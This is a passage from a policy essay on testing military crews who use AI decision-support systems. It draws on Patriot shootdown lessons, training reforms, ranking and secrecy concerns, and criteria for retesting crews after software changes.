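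According to Hawley, the Army had carried out part of this agenda by 2017. It accepted that the system is not always right, which he considers perhaps the most important change. It also added oversight to the chain of people who decide whether to fire. Instructors included incidents like those of 2003 in the training and taught crews how to query the system about a track so they could confirm or reject its label.

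But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training. It mostly added to or modified older courses instead of adopting the new approaches that specialists had recommended. Its personnel system still rotated soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient, a problem that instructors cannot fix by designing better lessons.

In tests of later Patriot software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. Hawley gives no counts, so we can't tell whether such incidents became rarer. But this pattern would be expected if crews had learned to recognise two famous accidents without learning to examine an unfamiliar track. A retest should therefore include errors the crews have not practised. If Unit A catches false missile labels after a course on them, organisers still don't know what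 it will do when the software assigns the wrong track number.

The Air Force made the strictest change. After the second shootdown, it began to require its approval for every Patriot shot, and it still did when Hawley wrote. The restriction surely prevented some mistaken shots, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get approval before firing at a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more of them, so the coalition never learned what harm the delay would have done. The restriction also makes the training reforms hard to judge, since either could explain a fall in mistaken shots.

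Hawley doubts that training can solve the whole problem. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, and he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job. An exercise that presents a new case every few minutes will miss this weakness. To test it, organisers would have to let a crew watch routine traffic for most of a shift before the wrong label appeared. This would produce very few judgments for the money, but they would be more relevant to General Vane's question.

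The Army had not met his third requirement either. Hawley wrote that Patriot's developers still left most serious evaluation until late, and that he saw the same problem in the programmes for its successors. With Maven, by contrast, operators and engineers worked on the software together. The first test by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, went rather badly, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. A drawback of developing software this way is that crews may have a different system every few months.

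### Fear of ranking, and secrecy

Units have good reason to fear being compared. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the Patriot launchers to ready, because the officer had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair, arguing that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and that the board was judging with hindsight. Crews that expect similar treatment after an exercise may reject every doubtful label or say little in the debrief.

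Rankings would also encourage units to practise for the test. Before 2003, Patriot training concentrated on getting crews certified for duty, and success in rote drills became the measure of readiness. If a service published rankings of its crews, commanders would have a strong incentive to drill them on last year's cases.

Organisers can give each unit its own results first and publish only totals for each service. But complete anonymity would conflict with CSET's certification scheme, because a commander has to know whether a particular crew is ready for duty. One compromise is to hold most sessions only for learning and tell crews in advance which ones count towards certification. Crews may be more careful in those sessions, and the difference would be worth measuring.

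Secrecy is harder to avoid because a list of the errors crews miss would help an enemy. CSET acknowledges that military leaders may want to keep all incident reports within official channels, but argues for publishing some. Other armed forces could then avoid the same accident, the public might trust the military more, and a foreign government would be less likely to mistake a software failure for an attack.

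The organisers of an exercise could classify the cases and release the general result. Allies could then learn that a second check reduced accepted errors from 60% to 15% without seeing the radar tracks or knowing which sensor the software misread. But they would have to trust the organisers' choice of cases, which affects the result. Releasing a small set of invented cases with the report would let other countries repeat the test with their own crews.

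### When new software calls for a retest

An exercise result shows how particular crews used a particular version of the software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways complain that policymakers have given AI decision-support systems little scrutiny and presume that they preserve human judgment. Organisers may therefore have to write their own rule for when a software update makes an old result unreliable.

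Organisers can begin without any crews, by running the saved inputs through the new version of the model and comparing its outputs with the old ones. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that this kind of test, with shared tasks and measures, should be a regular part of defence evaluation. A language model's outputs can vary even without an update, so organisers should run each version several times and look for changes larger than the usual variation. They should also repeat the test on a schedule, because a provider may replace a model without announcing it.

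Whether the crews need a retest depends on what has changed:

| Change | Retest the software? | Retest the crews? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair that should not affect the output | Yes, by running the saved cases | No, if output, timing and screen are the same |
| Different error rate or new kinds of error | Yes | Yes, with the new errors included |
| New wording, colours or order of options | Yes, to confirm that the labels are the same | Yes, on a sample of cases |
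| Workflow redesigned by the unit itself | Only if it changes what the AI receives | Yes |
| Move to a new region | Yes, with local data | Yes, if the errors change |

The changes in the last two rows involve no update from the manufacturer, so a rule based only on version numbers would miss them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe systems that let users build their own displays and rearrange the steps of a decision. With such a system, a unit could turn Unit B's careful procedure into one-click approval in an afternoon. CSET illustrates a move to a new region with software that finds flooded buildings in aerial images. A model trained on images of Houston might not work well in Germany, where the landscape looks very different.

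Even a clear improvement in the software can make an old score misleading. Suppose an update corrects ten of the 20 wrong labels, all of which Unit B had rejected. The share of wrong labels the crew accepts doubles from 10% (two of 20) to 20% (two of ten), although its behaviour is the same. If it accepts the ten corrected labels, it still gets 86 of the 100 tracks right, but the software alone now gets 90 right. The crew used to improve on the AI's answers and now makes them worse. Unit B may need to become more willing to accept labels, which is the opposite of what Unit A learned from the first exercise.

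No armed force can retest its crews every time an engineer changes the code. It could group the changes that affect what crews see into two or three releases a year, and test a sample of crews before each one. It would release urgent security repairs as soon as it had tested them on the saved cases. CSET recommends that commanders be able to reverse the deployment of an AI-DSS, and the same should apply to each release, so that crews can return to the old version if they do worse with the new one.
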